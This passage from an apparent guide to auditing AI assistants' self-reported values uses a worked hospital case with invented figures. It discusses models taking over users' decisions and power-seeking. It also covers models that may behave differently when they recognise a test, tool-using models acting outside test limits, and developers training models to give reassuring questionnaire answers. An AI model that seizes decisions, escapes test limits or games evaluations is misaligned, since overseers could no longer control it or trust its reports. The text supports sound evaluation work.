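A supplier cannot yet pass step 5 by citing studies of other models. The Standards allow evidence from elsewhere when there are many studies, they resemble the new situation and they agree with each other, but the studies of language models do not yet meet these conditions. In Kocielnik and colleagues' tests, even models from the same developer differed in whether their answers matched their behaviour. A correlation is also not enough to justify a fixed limit. If a contract requires a power score below 2.5, someone has to show how often models with that score take over decisions. The Standards recommend regression equations for this purpose.

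An auditor who rejects a claim should report whether the evidence for it is too weak or good evidence contradicts it. A customer may want to pay for more testing in the first case but not in the second.

### A worked case

Suppose a supplier tells a hospital that the new version of its assistant values security less than the old one, so it will defer less to authority. The hospital likes this because it wants an assistant that objects when a senior doctor enters the wrong dose. As evidence, the supplier reports average PVQ security scores of 4.9 for the old version and 4.3 for the new one, from 100 runs of one prompt. All figures in this case are invented.

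**Step 1.** The auditor finds two claims joined by "therefore". The first compares the two versions' security scores, and the second predicts behaviour. The prediction is still too vague because the hospital wants the assistant to follow its legitimate rules. The supplier agrees to claim only that the new assistant will less often carry out a mistaken or improper instruction from someone senior.

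The link between the claims is weak even in Schwartz's theory, where security is about safety and stability. Obedience is closer to conformity, a neighbouring value that the supplier did not mention.

**Step 2.** The supplier hands over the prompt, the settings and all the replies, and the auditor obtains the same averages from them.

**Step 3.** The score fails because all 100 runs used the same prompt. The auditor gives both versions the full questionnaire three times for each combination of 20 new prompts and two option orders, which takes 9,600 calls.

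| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw security score | 4.72 | 4.31 | −0.41 |
| Mean of all 40 items | 4.30 | 4.05 | −0.25 |
| Centred security score | +0.42 | +0.26 | −0.16 |

More than half of the drop in the raw score comes from the new version rating everything lower. The centred difference varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.30, so its standard error is 0.30/√20, or 0.067, and its 95% interval runs from −0.30 to −0.02. The comparison narrowly passes. The supplier may have picked security after seeing which of the ten scores had changed, but this doesn't affect the new result, because the auditor named security before collecting new data.

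**Step 4.** Both versions raise their security ratings by more than a point when they play someone who worries about safety. Unpublished items that the auditor has already tested on people also show the drop, at about the same size. The auditor can accept the first claim in a limited form, which is that across these prompts the new version rates security slightly lower relative to its other values than the old one did.

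**Step 5.** The supplier has no behavioural evidence. If the audit stopped here, the auditor would accept the comparison and report the claim about deference as unsupported. Under the Standards, strong evidence for one part of an interpretation does not reduce the need for evidence on the others. A drop in the conformity score would be more relevant than the drop in the security score, but it would still be self-report.

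The hospital pays for a test of 200 simulated tasks in which someone senior gives the assistant a mistaken or improper instruction, and clinicians judge whether the assistant carries it out without objecting. The old version does so in 31% of tasks and the new one in 34%. The interval for the change runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 10. The auditor rejects the supplier's prediction because any fall is probably too small to matter to the hospital.

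If deference had fallen, the tasks alone would have supported the claim about behaviour, but they would not have shown that deference fell because the model valued security less. One change in training could have lowered both the security score and deference. The hospital doesn't need to know the cause to decide which version to buy.

### When behaviour contradicts the score or is hard to test

When sources of evidence conflict, auditing standards require more work but don't specify which source should prevail. Similarly, the Testing Standards treat no type of evidence as inherently better, because its value depends on its quality and its relevance to the claim. For a claim about behaviour, behavioural results will usually outweigh questionnaire scores because they are more relevant, but the auditor should first check that both tests used the same model version and system prompt, and that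 the judge scored the replies correctly.

Suppose a model gives itself a power score of 1.4 but takes over the user's decision in 20% of tasks. If the scoring is sound, the auditor should base claims about the model's behaviour on the task results and give less weight to its other statements about itself. It is harder to interpret a model with a power score of 4.6 that takes over no decisions in 300 tasks, because the model might describe itself badly or the tasks might have missed the situations where it would act differently. The auditor can ask the model to explain its high ratings and write new tasks based on its explanations. If the model takes over no decisions in those tasks either, the auditor can accept that the behaviour is rare in the situations tested.

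Some behaviour is too dangerous to test directly, such as whether a model running a real hospital's drug supply would override the staff during an emergency. The auditor can instead use a copy of the system with false records, or test a milder form of the behaviour. Even simulations need precautions, because a model with tools may act outside the limits of the test. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary US practices for such incidents, including watching for unexpected activity and confirming that the incident is contained before the model resumes work.

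When a behaviour is too dangerous to test, the auditor should report it as unknown. A supplier might argue that the questionnaire is the best evidence available, because a simulation may not predict real conduct if the model recognises it as a test, and internal measurements have their own problems. The Standards offer some support for this argument, since they accept that people may have to rely on less data where data are expensive to collect. But they also allow stricter requirements when the stakes are higher, which should take priority here because behaviour that is too dangerous to test usually involves high stakes. Once the behaviour is reported as unknown, the hospital can avoid depending on it, for example by requiring a pharmacist to approve every order.

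An auditor with only a customer's access has less access than AAL-1 provides. Brundage and colleagues say that most outside assessments of AI today rely on public information and public products. The auditor can still do all five steps on the current product, including behavioural tests, but cannot see a hidden system prompt or confirm that other customers get the same model. The conclusion should cover only the product the auditor tested, on the dates of the test.

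An auditor may be unable to compare an assistant with an older version. If the supplier in the worked case had withdrawn the old assistant, the auditor could not have repeated the test in step 3. The supplier's own figures would then have supported only a record claim about how each version answered one prompt. To fix this, the supplier would have to restore access to the old version, and a customer can ask for such access in the contract before the next update.

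### Whether a worrying score should count for more

Financial auditors trust inquiry more to reveal problems than to rule them out, and there is a statistical argument for treating questionnaires the same way. Training and social desirability bias push models towards flattering answers, so an unflattering answer should be stronger evidence than a flattering one.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models tend to take control from users, and 20 of those 100 give themselves a high power score. Of the other 900, only 18 do. A high score then raises the probability that a model has this tendency from 10% to 53% (20 out of 38). A low score reduces it only to about 8%, because most of the models with the tendency also score low.

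A false reassurance is also more serious than a false alarm, because trusting it could harm patients, while following up a false alarm might take a few hundred extra tasks.

The argument depends on false alarms being rare, which there is good reason to doubt. A model that agrees with everything or favours the last option will score high on power however it behaves at work. If 135 of the 900 harmless models scored high instead of 18, a high score would raise the probability that a model is harmful only from 10% to 13%. Nobody has measured these rates for the PVQ, but worrying answers to fixed-choice questionnaires predicted behaviour poorly in the studies by Einwiller, Jung and their colleagues.

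A questionnaire with many items can also produce an alarming answer by chance. If each of the 40 items had an independent 2% chance of producing a strange answer, more than half of harmless models would give at least one. The Standards require a specific justification for interpreting single items, which protects a developer from an auditor who searches the replies for the worst one.

A further objection is that if auditors count worrying scores against a model but give reassuring ones no weight, its developer has a strong incentive to train it to give reassuring answers. That is much easier than changing the model's behaviour, and would remove whatever information the questionnaire contained.

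The case for giving high and low scores unequal weight is strongest when the auditor is deciding what to investigate. A high power score that persists across prompts and passes the content checks is a good reason to test for power-seeking behaviour, even though the score alone would never justify a finding. A low score is not a reason to cancel tests already planned. The written conclusion should hold high and low scores to the same standard, so an auditor who would not certify a model as safe because it describes itself as modest should not call another model dangerous because it describes itself as ambitious.
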